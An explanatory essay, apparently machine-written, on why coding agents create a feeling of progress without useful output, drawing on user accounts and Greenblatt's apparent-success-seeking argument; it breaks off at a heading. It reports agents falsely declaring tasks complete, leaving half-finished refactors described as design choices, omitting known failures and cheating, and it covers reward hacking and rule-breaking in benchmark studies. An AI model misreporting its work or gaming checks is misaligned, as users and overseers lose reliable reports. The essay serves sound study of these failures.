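# Why coding agents can produce a feeling of progress without much useful output

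## What coding agents do, and what counts as progress

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and change software with little supervision. A person types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens the project's files, edits them, runs the result and reports back. Two well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some users report being disappointed by sessions that felt productive and clear at the time but left little usable work or understanding.

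In a 2026 thread on Kaj_Sotala's *Kaj's shortform feed* (2018), a page of short posts and replies on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user dynomight mentioned knowing many people who had become absorbed in building elaborate note-taking systems with tools such as Claude Code, and whose only visible output was more talk about the system. Another user, AMCAM, recognised the behaviour. AMCAM was building spaced repetition software, which schedules when a learner sees each flashcard again, and wrote that Claude Code frequently gives its user a "feeling of progress" but yields "very little useful output". AMCAM added that the models had also, for some reason, become good at giving a feeling of clarity without much insight into the problem.

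One person's comment is weak evidence of how common the experience is, and AMCAM measured nothing. The comment is useful because it contrasts that experience with what worked for the same user. AMCAM found ordinary chat in a browser "pretty unbeatable" for learning a concept, such as what a CRDT is (a data structure that lets people edit separate copies and merge them without conflicts), and for finding human authors to read about it. Reformatting also went well, such as turning a paper into a presentation or loose notes into an organised document. Reviews gave mixed results because they raised real problems along with many false alarms that took time to rule out.

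The successful uses rely on a source outside the chat. Someone who turns a paper into slides can soon check the slides against the paper. Someone who asks what to read about CRDTs learns from the reading itself, so the agent only has to recommend suitable material. An open-ended software project has no such source to check the result against.

### From the prompt to the final message

A coding agent combines a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, with an ordinary program, often called a harness, that gives the model tools. *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, 2026) compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body. *Agentic Engineering Patterns* (Willison, 2026) says that the defining characteristic of a coding agent is that it can execute the code it writes, and that nobody should assume generated code works until it has been run.

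Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a session into three phases that repeat and blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If a user types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether the software does what it should), Claude Code might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. The result of each step goes back into the model's input, and the model uses it to choose the next step rather than following a script. It sometimes takes dozens of steps in a row.

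The user sees some of these steps much better than others.

| Step | What the agent does | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Splits the request into smaller tasks | A task list, or a full written plan if the user asks for one |
| Read | Searches the project and opens files | File names and search terms, seldom the contents |
| Edit | Changes the files | The changed lines, often faster than anyone could read them |
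| Test | Runs the software and its tests | The command and a shortened version of its output |
| Summarise | Writes a closing message | All of it |

How closely a person follows the middle rows depends partly on the settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the program asks before each file edit and command. In auto mode, which recent versions start in, a separate automatic check called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones, so the user doesn't have to look at any of them. The classifier checks for danger, so it doesn't block edits that are harmless but pointless.

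Users see less of the work on long jobs. An agent can pass part of a job to a subagent, which works in a separate conversation and sends back only a summary, so the main agent's report to the user may itself be based on a summary. When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, Claude Code compresses it, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Claude Code records every message, action and result in a plain text file on the user's computer, but reading that file takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. In *flow state* (2026), a blogger who uses Claude Code wonders who decided which messages reach the user during the quiet stretches of editing and testing, and whether the pleasant rhythm of a session is deliberate.

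In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent stops when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. It hands back "something it believes works", and the user takes over. Lynch recalls that in February 2025 agents often declared a task finished when they had barely begun it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the agent that did the work is still the one that declares it complete.

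Some users have set up coding agents to plan, build, review and merge features without needing a person at any step. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. One session acted as manager and wrote no code. For each feature, it started a new agent and approved that agent's plan. The agent built the feature and supplied tests and a screen recording as proof. Two other AI systems then reviewed the change, the agent fixed the problems they found, and the manager merged the result into the app.

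The model was working for 26% of the night, a little under four hours. An analysis agent calculated that figure from the session records and estimated that it had misclassified about a tenth of the time. Much of the rest of the night went on tests, builds and waiting, so a terminal that is busy until morning is a poor guide to how much thinking the model did. The 11 merged features are a better guide, though merging a feature doesn't mean that anyone uses it.

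### From a line of code to a user

One ordinary feature illustrates the remaining distance. Lynch maintains a web app that makes shareable links to uploaded files, and recently used an agent to add optional passphrase protection to the links. The agent split the job into ten subtasks, and the change added about 1,500 lines of code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes a series of stages in software production, of which writing lines of code is the first. The developer or the agent groups related changes, adds a short description and records them as a commit, which anyone can later reverse. When the feature seems complete, its commits go into a pull request, which signals that they are ready for review. Other developers inspect the code, ask for modifications and eventually merge it into the project's main branch. Somebody then packages the main branch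 as a release, a numbered version with a list of what has changed. After that, people who run the app have to install the new version, and some of them have to want the new feature, in this case a passphrase on a link.

Activity can rise at any of these stages without rising at the next. Lines of code are the easiest to inflate, since an agent can write 1,500 where 500 would do, or discard three versions before committing a fourth. The number of commits rises when work is split into small pieces. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used an agent to speed up Liquid, the company's open-source template engine, and Willison reports that the resulting pull request lists 93 commits from around 120 automated experiments. The work was useful, making Liquid 53% faster on the benchmarks, but it could be counted as 93 commits or one pull request.

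Pull requests can pile up when nobody has time to read them. Willison complains of developers who send their collaborators code that they have not reviewed themselves. This counts as output for the sender but leaves everyone else with more work. Collaborators can't easily tell from a pull request's description whether anyone has read the code, because today's agents are, as Willison puts it elsewhere, "great at writing PR descriptions". Merged code may wait months to be released and then go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increase lines of code much more than releases, with no rise in the total use of new apps.

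Much of a developer's job also lies outside this ladder. One developer in *becausecurious's shortform* estimates that even a few years ago coding took up perhaps 40% of the working week, often less. Suppose an agent makes coding four times as fast and nothing else changes. Work that took 100 hours would then take 70, so the whole job would go about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, 60 hours of other work would remain. The same developer finds that some of this other work has grown, because colleagues with agents produce more output, which takes more coordination.

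### Two kinds of progress

Apparent progress is how far a project seems to have advanced, judging by activity, summaries and the user's impression. Ten ticked subtasks and a confident closing message, for example, add to apparent progress. Actual progress is how far the project has advanced towards something that works, that people use, or that answers the user's question. An example is when a stranger puts a passphrase on a link and a visitor without the passphrase can't open it.

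A feeling of progress usually comes with useful output, so people treat the feeling as a guide to the output. But the feeling can also come without any useful output. Suppose an agent produces a convincing video of itself reproducing a bug. Reproducing a bug is normally a solid first step towards fixing it, but if the agent staged the bug in an artificial environment, the developer knows no more about the real one than before.

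Understanding the code counts as progress when later work depends on it. Willison uses the term "cognitive debt" for developers losing track of how their agents' code works. This hardly matters for a simple feature. But if developers no longer understand the core of their application, they can't reason about it with confidence, and planning the next feature gets harder. A session can therefore add working code and still set a project back, which none of the counts above measure.

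Speed gain is how much less time a given set of tasks takes with AI. For example, ten bug fixes that used to take ten hours now take five. Value gain is how much more valuable a person's total work is with AI, even if they choose different tasks. If they spend the five saved hours building a tool that nobody uses, the value gain is zero.

The two gains differ because people decide to build different things when code takes less time to produce. Willison notes that a few hundred lines of clean, tested code have always taken most developers a full day or more, so a feature had to be worth many times the effort of building it. For example, a developer might consider a feature worth three hours of work when building it by hand would take ten. Without an agent, the developer sensibly doesn't build it. With an agent that needs one hour of attention, the developer builds it and comes out two hours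 ahead. The speed gain is tenfold and nine hours appear to be saved, but the developer would never have spent those nine hours. Adding up such savings over a month overstates the benefit, even if every feature was worth building.

The sum can also be negative. In *Some Days I Hate My Coding Agents*, Eisele (2026) uses "creation high" for the excitement of discovering that an idea has become possible, and adds that developers also have to test, review and understand every new prototype. If that work takes three more hours in the example, the developer has spent four hours on a feature worth three hours.

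How easily anyone can notice such a loss depends on the task. A hard-to-check task has no quick, objective test of success. Design, research and writing are typical examples, and one close to AMCAM's project would be working out which flashcard schedule makes people remember more. Andreas Kling's work on the Ladybird web browser, which Willison describes as a case study, was much easier to check. Kling used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine into the programming language Rust, and required the new version's output to match the old one's byte for byte. The port ran to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks instead of several months. The work was unlikely to look further along than it was, because a faulty translation would have produced different output.

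Many projects mix the two kinds of task. Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had a group of Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a machine can run. The compiler expert Chris Lattner compared the result to a competent textbook implementation, but he thought several design choices suggested optimisation for passing tests rather than for general abstractions. A test suite can establish whether a compiler handles a given program, but it is much less help in judging whether the design will still work well as the project grows.

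Kling's port and Lütke's speed-up show that coding agents can be useful. It is still unclear when apparent progress differs from actual progress, and why a user may not notice. Anthropic's economic researchers offer one hint. In their data, success with Claude Code depends on how well people understand the problem they are trying to solve, not on whether they trained as programmers. That fits AMCAM's complaint, which was about missing insight as much as missing output, but it does not explain where the false clarity came from.

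There are four main views on why coding agents give users a feeling of progress. One is that agents make their work look better than it is, so users who are impressed are responding reasonably to a misleading report. Another is that the feeling comes from the activity and the pleasure of building, and that users would have it even if the agent reported everything accurately. A third is that the work is real, but much of it has little value or is still waiting for people to review it, decide on it and coordinate around it. The most optimistic view is that the progress is mostly real, and that sessions like AMCAM's are exceptions.

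## How users discovered that the progress was only apparent

The fullest account of such a discovery is Lalit Maganti's *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI* (2026), which describes a project that ended well. Maganti built syntaqlite, a set of tools for people who write queries in SQLite, a widely used database. The work took about 250 hours over three months of evenings, weekends and holidays. Maganti tried to back each claim with a project journal, the coding transcripts or the commit history, so the account relies less on memory than most.

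Syntaqlite's tools tidy a query's layout and flag mistakes in it. They all depend on a parser, the component that works out a query's grammatical structure, and any error in the parser carries over into the tools. SQLite has no formal specification to build a parser from, so Maganti had to extract the relevant parts of SQLite's dense source code and then specify how each of more than 400 grammar rules fits into the structure. The work was hard and tedious, and he had put it off for eight years.

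### A working demo and a restart

Over Christmas 2025, Maganti decided to test whether Claude Code could build the whole thing. Through most of January he acted as a "semi-technical manager" and left almost all the design and all the implementation to the agent. By the end he had a parser, a formatter, a web page for trying them out, and more than 500 tests.

In late January he read the code in detail and found that it was "complete spaghetti". Functions were scattered across files with no clear plan, a few files ran to several thousand lines, and he didn't understand large parts of the scripts that extracted the parser from SQLite. He threw the code away and started again.

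The parser and formatter in the demo both worked. But Maganti wanted a foundation that he could use for more ambitious tools and also build into the software he maintains at work, and he judged this code too fragile for that. Someone trying out the web page could hardly have noticed how hard the code would be to change, because the page only ran what the code could already do.

Maganti had seen earlier warnings. Several times in January, he thought of a new test case and realised that the design of a whole component was wrong. The 500 tests were reassuring, but they covered only the situations that he or the agent had thought of. He also kept postponing design decisions, because the agent could restructure code so easily that waiting seemed harmless. Meanwhile, the code stayed confusing, which made it harder for him to think about the design.

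For the second attempt, he moved most of the code to the programming language Rust and made all the decisions himself. He settled the design before asking for code, reviewed every change, and set up automatic checks on the agent's output. After each large batch of code, he asked himself whether it was ugly and, if so, had the agent restructure it. The core features came together in February, and he released version 0.1 in mid-March.

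### Where the agent helped Maganti and where it didn't

Maganti found that the agent's usefulness depended on how well he knew what he wanted. He understood the parser rules deeply and knew what each one should produce, so he could check the agent's version of a rule within a minute or two. The work went faster than he could have managed alone.

He could describe the result he wanted from the formatter but didn't know how to achieve it. The agent taught him Wadler-Lindig pretty printing, a method for laying out code that he had never heard of, and pointed him to the papers on it. He could judge whether the output was heading in the right direction, but he had to stay engaged rather than simply accept it.

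He didn't know what he wanted the architecture (how the project's parts fit together) to be. He spent weeks following the agent through designs that "felt productive in the moment but collapsed under scrutiny". He wonders whether thinking it through without AI would have been faster. After going back and checking, he describes something close to AMCAM's complaint about a feeling of clarity without much insight.

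Knowing the subject didn't always prevent problems. In early March, Maganti was already reviewing every change, but he still had to spend several days repairing syntaqlite's public interface, the commands that other programmers would call, because the agent had made a mess that any experienced engineer would have avoided. No test can establish whether an interface is pleasant to use, but he caught the problem before the release.

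Maganti made some progress in January, though much less than the demo suggested, so his statement that he lost the month is a little harsh. He proved that the approach could work, came away with tests he could reuse, and started on something he had avoided for years. He credits AI with the project's existence and with extras he would probably have skipped, such as the documentation site. Nobody knows how long a careful start would have taken.

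Accounts like this can show that apparent progress sometimes exceeds actual progress, and how that happens, but not how often. People write about projects that surprised them. Someone whose agent did a good job has little to report, and so does someone who never looked at the code and still believes it works. Without their accounts, the problem could look either rarer or more common than it is.

### Reading the code

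Other developers have made the same discovery by reading their code. In *After months of coding with LLMs*, Willison quotes Alberto Fortin, an experienced developer who in 2025 used AI to rewrite an existing system with two technologies that were new to him. Fortin had looked at the results as he went, but he was aiming for speed and hadn't sat down just to review the code. When he did so one morning, he found two files in the same folder that had similar names and did very similar things in different ways.

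Duplicated code like this can work well at first, but it causes trouble when someone needs to change the behaviour and has to find every copy.

A user who reads along can find the same faults much sooner. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* is a researcher's account of using mainly Claude Code, for at least 15 hours a day, to build a program that analyses code in a specialised language. The agent often duplicated existing code. It also used regular expressions (simple text-matching patterns) for jobs that required a proper analysis of the language. When the researcher asked it to remove them all, it left some in and reported that they were gone. The researcher began stopping the agent as soon as a regular expression appeared, to inspect it.

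This project reached a usable result, and the researcher estimates that it would have taken about a month without agents. But with agents the researcher worked 15 hours a day for two weeks, which is 210 hours, and a month of 40-hour weeks is about 170. Whether the agents saved any working time depends on how many hours a day the researcher would have worked without them. They did help the researcher finish sooner, which mattered because the deadline was tight.

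### Changing the code or explaining it

People who don't read the code may find out when they try to change it. Storey (2026), a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, describes a team of students in a course on founding a startup who, in week 7 or 8, could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, and at first Storey did too.

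In an interview for Tech Lead Journal's *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, Storey adds that at the start of the autumn 2025 course, a teaching assistant showed the students that agents could build in minutes what had taken him a whole term the year before. Storey encouraged the students to use AI, and within a few weeks they had working first versions of their products. Their early weekly reflections were full of excitement at how fast they were learning.

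About eight weeks in, some students told Storey that a change they needed was hard to make. It didn't sound hard to her, so she asked them to describe the product's architecture, and they couldn't do it very well. They also didn't know which teammates understood which parts, and they struggled to explain why some features existed. One team came to a halt. On another, a student with a lot of work experience persuaded the others to stop and redo some of the work while they still could.

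The failed change alerted the students to a problem, but they needed Storey's questions to identify it. They had assumed that building quickly meant they were learning, and nothing had tested that assumption for two months of a roughly three-month course.

It is less clear that the students ended up worse off. In earlier years, teams had struggled to get a very simple first version to users, which took them six to eight weeks. A team that gets stuck in week 8 with a working product may still be ahead of where it would have been without agents. Storey doesn't compare the finished products, so her account is better evidence about the students' understanding than about their output.

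### A refactor that changed almost nothing

One failed game project had a fault that the usual way of checking the work couldn't have exposed. *Post-mortem of my failed attempt to vibe-code a metroidvania game* is a forum post by a man with a 15-year career in cybersecurity. He wanted to make a metroidvania, a game in which the player explores a large connected world and gradually opens up more of it. He had never used Godot, the game-making software he chose, and he decided to direct and test while AI wrote all the code. He spent about 40 hours on the project over a couple of months.

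In the first three or four hours he had a test room and a character that could run, jump, climb ladders and save the game. Then he tried to add enemies and combat, but couldn't get them to work with any prompt. He thought he was using AI badly, so he spent about two weeks building a better process. He wrote a roadmap with milestones, set up project-management software, connected it to his AI tools, and created four or five AI "personas" with different jobs. He learned a lot from this work, but the game was no further along.

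He then asked the new system to reorganise the code that controlled the player into a state machine. In this design, the character is always in one named state, such as jumping or climbing, and each state has its own code. The game worked afterwards, and he felt he had made a breakthrough.

Before asking other developers for their opinion, he asked the AI to look for glaring problems. It reported that the state machine was little more than a label that the old code looked up, and that none of the logic had moved. Playing the game couldn't have revealed this, because this kind of reorganisation is supposed to leave the game's behaviour unchanged.

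His attempts to fix it broke more than they repaired, and he gave up. An earlier embarrassment had prompted the check. He had spent 20 hours on a different AI-built project, a display that estimated how stressed a chess player was during a game, and learned only when he shared it that the estimates weren't good enough to be useful. He wished he had heard that sooner.

### Using what the agent built

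The code can also be good enough and still go unused. Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer, spent two months prompting Claude heavily and hardly slept when he first got hooked. In *Agent Psychosis*, Ronacher (2026) says he built many tools that he "did not end up using" much. He had felt great about quite a few of them. Some didn't work as he had expected, but there were others he simply didn't want, and it took him "quite a bit longer" to realise that than to build them.

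Maganti found his code hard to follow when he read it, and the students' product broke when they changed it. Ronacher had to notice that he wasn't using his tools, and an unused tool produces no error message. This may be why he is so vague about when he found out.

Ronacher thinks developers take even longer to discover the problem when the people around them share their enthusiasm. If a developer only spends time with others building in the same way, nobody looks at the code, and it may take an outsider to point out that a project makes little sense. Even then, the developer may not accept it. As a maintainer, Ronacher rejects poor AI-written pull requests from people who sincerely believe they have helped, and he finds they often can't see what was wrong. He still calls agents "a huge productivity boost" and isn't arguing that people should stop using them.

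Willison had a similar experience over the same winter's holidays. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) describes a version of JavaScript written in Python, which ran in a browser through several layers of other software. He concluded that nobody needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked" JavaScript, and has since quietly retired quite a few other projects from those weeks. These projects may have been worth doing as experiments, since he was trying to find out what the new models could do, but they would be a poor measure of how much useful software he had produced.

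When someone does depend on a feature, the discovery can come much faster. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes a feature that was supposed to mark a show as live at its start time, so that he no longer had to do it on his phone from his seat. The program checked every minute, but it expected dates in a different format from the one it received, so each time it logged an error and carried on. It ran for 24 hours, about 1,440 checks, without ever marking a show as live. People wrote bugs like this long before coding agents existed, but this one illustrates that a program can keep running without doing what it was built to do.

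### Going back to the original question

One LessWrong user could compare Claude Code's progress with their own because they did the same task by hand while it worked separately. The task was to search more than a million lines of code for places where one visitor's data could leak into another visitor's request after a planned change. The user wanted a complete list, with a failing test to demonstrate each leak. They finished in about four hours, despite stopping often to help Claude. After seven hours Claude was still working, and it had already declared success several times and wrongly said that the change was safe.

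The user could reject these reports quickly because the original request had included an example of a leak, and Claude's first lists left it out. At one point Claude wrote scripts to find the leaks, got an empty file when it combined their results, and concluded that there were no leaks. Two of its early tests failed, as requested, but only because they effectively checked whether true was false, which the user didn't notice until later.

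The user let Claude continue, and it built a 4,000-line system that mapped the dependencies between parts of the codebase. To the user's surprise, the system worked. They spent two days exploring it and reporting the bugs it found. Then they realised that these weren't the kind of bug they had been looking for, and that their team already had more known bugs than it could ever fix.

These were real bugs, and Claude had built a real tool, so testing would not have exposed the problem. To see it, the user had to remember what they had set out to do. When asked later whether they had lost the time to helping Claude, the user said no, they had spent it on a shiny toy that made playing feel like work.

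Claude did better on the part that the user had expected to be hardest. With a template and some prompting, it wrote working tests for five of the seven leaks that the user had demonstrated, and for one of the four that the user suspected but couldn't prove. The user worried that readers would conclude that AI doesn't help with programming, even though AI had generated about three-quarters of the code the user merged.

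### What newer models have changed

Most of these projects used models from late 2025 or earlier. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts three large jumps in ability between November 2025 and November 2026. The failed game's developer concluded that agents can build only prototypes, but that conclusion is out of date.

Games are a good example of the change. In August 2026, Willison had Claude Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist that looked like a game but played poorly, and another model's version became dull after about 90 seconds. *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (Willison, 2026) reports that by October he had made four games without looking at the code and really enjoyed playing them. They were small browser games, and he could judge each one by playing it. He needed to know whether the code was tidy only if he wanted to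 keep building on it.

Newer models can also get abandoned projects working, but they don't give anyone a reason to want them. In January, Willison used AI to build a Python program for running WebAssembly, a format that lets software written in many languages run in a browser. He calls it one of his "folly projects", and he left it alone for months. Claude Opus 5.5 then made 42 commits with little guidance, after which the program handled almost all of the WebAssembly specification, but Willison still wouldn't trust it.

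Maganti and Fortin found their problems by reading the code, which has become harder as agents write more of it. Rick Brewster, the author of the image editor Paint.NET, used Claude to write a replacement for a Windows graphics library. In a comment that Willison quotes, Brewster says he can't possibly review all 180,000 lines. He had worked on the rest of the program, about 700,000 lines, for more than 20 years. He found some "really bad design or architecture decisions" in Claude's code and had them corrected, but he can't know how many are left in the parts he hasn't read.

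## The view that agents make their work look better than it is

During the search for data leaks, Claude declared success several times before it had a correct list. Reports like that could explain much of the feeling of progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued for this view in detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He uses "misaligned" to mean that an AI isn't really trying to do what it is supposed to do, and he is describing everyday behaviour rather than plots against humanity. In his experience, agents oversell their work, play down or omit problems, stop early, and report that they have finished "when they clearly haven't". He sees this mostly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check.

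He describes the user's experience much as AMCAM does. When he works on a hard-to-check task, he often feels he is making decent or even great progress, and realises only later that the AI was much less useful than it seemed. He thinks AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well.

### Unfinished work and missing warnings

Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project in Claude Code, which included reproducing a paper on the "reversal curse" (a model that has learned that A is B often can't say that B is A). He told the agent that it was working alone and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this at the end.

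The final messages on such jobs tend to include a long list of everything the agent has done, sometimes with check marks. Greenblatt finds these lists uninformative, but they strongly imply that the agent has done what he asked. The parts left undone are usually the tricky ones, where nobody can tell at a glance whether the work is complete.

Sometimes the agent finishes the task but doesn't tell the user something they obviously need to know. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done, and he found out when he tried to use the machines. In another case, agents built a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps of reasoning, but each question already contained the answer to one of the steps. The agent didn't mention this when he asked to see some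 of the data and it showed him a nicely formatted sample, but it pointed out the problem at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

He also had several agents work separately on raising a score, and asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach got its high score by blatant cheating. A careful reader could work this out from the merging agent's description, but the agent didn't flag the cheating, and Greenblatt wasted time having it combine and tune the approaches.

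Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way, but one of his examples comes close. To keep Opus 4.5 from stopping early, he set up the software so that the agent could exit only by writing a set sentence, something like a promise that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through the whole checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. He calls that statement "clearly a lie", though the agent may have treated the sentence as just the command for exiting.

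### A refactor that left the old code running

Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactor, a reorganisation of existing code. His project was written mostly in ordinary Python, which generally finishes one step before starting the next. He wanted to convert it to asynchronous code, or async, which can run other steps while waiting for a slow one. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points.

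Opus 4.5 began with a plan that listed the changes, included testing them, and made it pretty clear that the whole project should end up using async. The agent then wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. It added none of the interruptions and did no testing.

The existing tests still passed because they ran the old functions, which the agent hadn't changed. Similarly, if an electrician runs new cables through a house without connecting them, every lamp still works because the old wiring is still in use.

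In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for "backward compatibility". Programmers often keep old functions so that other software relying on them doesn't break. The summary was accurate about the old functions, but it made the missing half of the job sound like a considerate design decision.

Greenblatt found the problem when he spot-checked the program and it didn't work. He asked the agent how things worked, and it still didn't mention the missing parts. Then he asked whether it had implemented the async refactor, and it said it hadn't. He told it to remove the old functions and use async everywhere. It did part of this and again didn't say the rest was missing, so he had to prompt it several more times to check whether it had finished.

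The metroidvania developer's state machine had the same fault, which also came to light only when he asked.

Greenblatt acknowledges that the example mixes ability with willingness. The tests called the old functions, so removing those functions would have meant editing the tests or letting them fail. He suspects that training had discouraged both. Developers penalise models for failing tests and also for rewriting them, which is a common way to cheat. For an agent trained to avoid both, leaving the old code alone would be safest.

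### How training could reward a misleading report

Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking. Across many kinds of task, the AI tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He offers the idea as speculation. He suspects the tendency comes from a mix of habits that happened to score well in training, helped along by something like motivated reasoning, and he doesn't think the models are deliberately deceiving people.

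The explanation starts with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever earned high scores. If the task is simple, such as sorting a list, a program can check the result. For a research project or a large piece of software, the grader may be a person or another AI with limited time, who judges the work partly by what the model wrote about it.

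Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts English and Spanish customer complaints by cause. The program works for English but not for Spanish. The agent could write either of these reports.

| | Report that admits the failure | Report that leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent writes | "The program found the right cause for 182 of 200 English complaints. It got only 11 of 40 Spanish ones right, and I don't know why." | "The program found the right cause for 182 of 200 complaints. It accepts text in any language." |
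| Score from a grader who reads only the report | 7 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Score from a grader who also tries the Spanish complaints | 7 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

Every statement in the second report is true. The program does accept Spanish text, but it usually sorts it wrongly. A grader who reads only the reports sees a failure in only one of them, so the less useful report gets the higher score.

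Occasional checks may not be enough to fix this. If the grader tries the Spanish complaints in a fraction *p* of cases, the report that leaves out the failure earns 9 − 6*p* points on average, while the honest one always earns 7. Leaving out the failure therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below one third. A grader who checks a quarter of the reports would still train the model to leave failures out, because reports that do so would average 7.5 points and honest ones 7.

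Skipping the Spanish part would work even better, because an agent that never tried it could write the second report without knowing of any failure, and would finish sooner. Greenblatt suggests that training may favour finishing sooner, by penalising long attempts or by cutting off and failing those that exceed a length limit.

After enough tasks like this, the model can become more likely to avoid the parts where it might visibly fail and to write confidently about the rest, even without a plan to deceive anyone. If the habit carries over to real use, the user is in the same position as the grader who reads only the report.

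Greenblatt infers this cause from how the models behave, and he isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if companies graded perfectly. There is some support for parts of the explanation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests agents on multi-step tasks that they can complete honestly or by exploiting a shortcut. On identical tasks, R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cheated substantially more often than V3, a related DeepSeek model that had been through less reinforcement learning. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic found in August that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

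These findings are about reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Overselling is a milder fault, and an agent can oversell without cheating. A direct test of Greenblatt's explanation would train two copies of a model on the same hard-to-check tasks. The first copy's grader would read only its reports, while the second's would inspect the work. If Greenblatt is right, the first copy should leave more of its failures out of its reports on new tasks.

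### Conceptual work

Separately, Greenblatt complains that on tasks that are very hard to check, mainly conceptual work and writing, AIs seem to "barely try at all" and often come across as just bullshitting. He expects the causes to be related to those of apparent-success-seeking, but partly different.

This part of his case bears most directly on AMCAM's complaint about clarity without insight. Suppose AMCAM asks an agent which flashcard schedule would make people remember the most. The agent could reply with a tidy comparison of three schedules and a recommendation. The reply would be easy to follow, and AMCAM might feel that the question had become clearer. But the agent may not have done the difficult part, which is to consider what evidence would favour one schedule over another.

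Someone can eventually find what's missing from unfinished code by running it, but there is no similar test for a weak explanation. That may be why Maganti spent weeks on designs that didn't hold up.

Greenblatt gives much less evidence for this complaint than for the one about unfinished work. He describes no conceptual task in detail, and "barely try" is hard to establish from the outside. A person may write the same shallow essay out of laziness or because they have nothing deeper to say. One test is to push the same model to keep working and reject its first answers. If its ideas get much better, it could have done more the first time, but if the second and third attempts are just as shallow, it probably couldn't have.

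### Ability, memory and tone

Many of the same reports could have less troubling explanations. The agent may have failed to detect that its work was incomplete, it may have been running out of room in its context window, or it may have been agreeing with a user who was already convinced that the work was going well.

Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell whether the cause is a lack of ability or a bad disposition. His evidence for disposition is that agents frequently give the right answer as soon as he asks. If an agent can immediately say that it didn't finish, it had the information to say so earlier. The failed setup script is a particularly good example, because the error messages were already in the conversation when the agent reported that it was done.

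An agent's admission is weaker evidence when the question suggests that there is a problem. Greenblatt says that when he asks an AI to look for issues, it sometimes takes this as a hint that there is one. Once it kept asking him which issue he meant, when there wasn't any. A proper test would therefore ask the same question of agents that had finished their work and agents that hadn't. If both groups confessed equally often, the user couldn't use a confession to judge whether the work was finished.

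The pattern of mistakes could also help show whether agents hide problems they know about, but only to a limited extent. Greenblatt almost never sees an agent say that it may have done a bad job. This could be because agents hide their doubts or because they are bad at spotting their own errors. The informative cases are those where the problem appears in the agent's record but not in its report.

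Studies of cheating have found many cases where the model had considered whether its actions were allowed. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models cyber-security challenges with rules about what they could do, then used another AI to search the records for violations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

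Similarly, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. The models often treated the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Most of the episodes were therefore probably not accidental, but the rationales could be either excuses or honest misjudgments of what the task allowed.

In the benchmark, simple changes to the test environment that made cheating harder cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or nearly 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed just as many tasks. If they had cheated only because they couldn't do the tasks honestly, their success rate should have dropped. But ability also matters, because models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Agents seem most likely to cheat when a task is hard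 to do honestly and the environment still lets them cheat.

Some of the early stopping happens because models run out of room. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and Opus 4.5 often finished just before it reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Opus 4.6 had a limit of a million tokens. It left far fewer tasks badly incomplete, and Greenblatt credits most of this improvement to the larger window. But Opus 4.6 also tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its limit. A shortage of room also doesn't explain why a model wouldn't say that a task is unfinished, since that takes only one sentence.

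The user's tone probably matters most in long, friendly conversations. Greenblatt thinks it explains many of the extreme cases called "AI psychosis", especially those involving older models such as GPT-4o. In these cases, a user becomes convinced of a great discovery that turns out to be nonsense. The user's tone doesn't explain his own cases well, because many of his agents worked for hours without a user to please. But he thinks agents pick up the tone of any text they are given, including other agents' write-ups, so one overconfident report can lead to more. Researchers could measure the effect of the user's tone by giving agents the same task with excited, neutral and doubtful users, then comparing the reports with the work.

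### How far Greenblatt's experience applies

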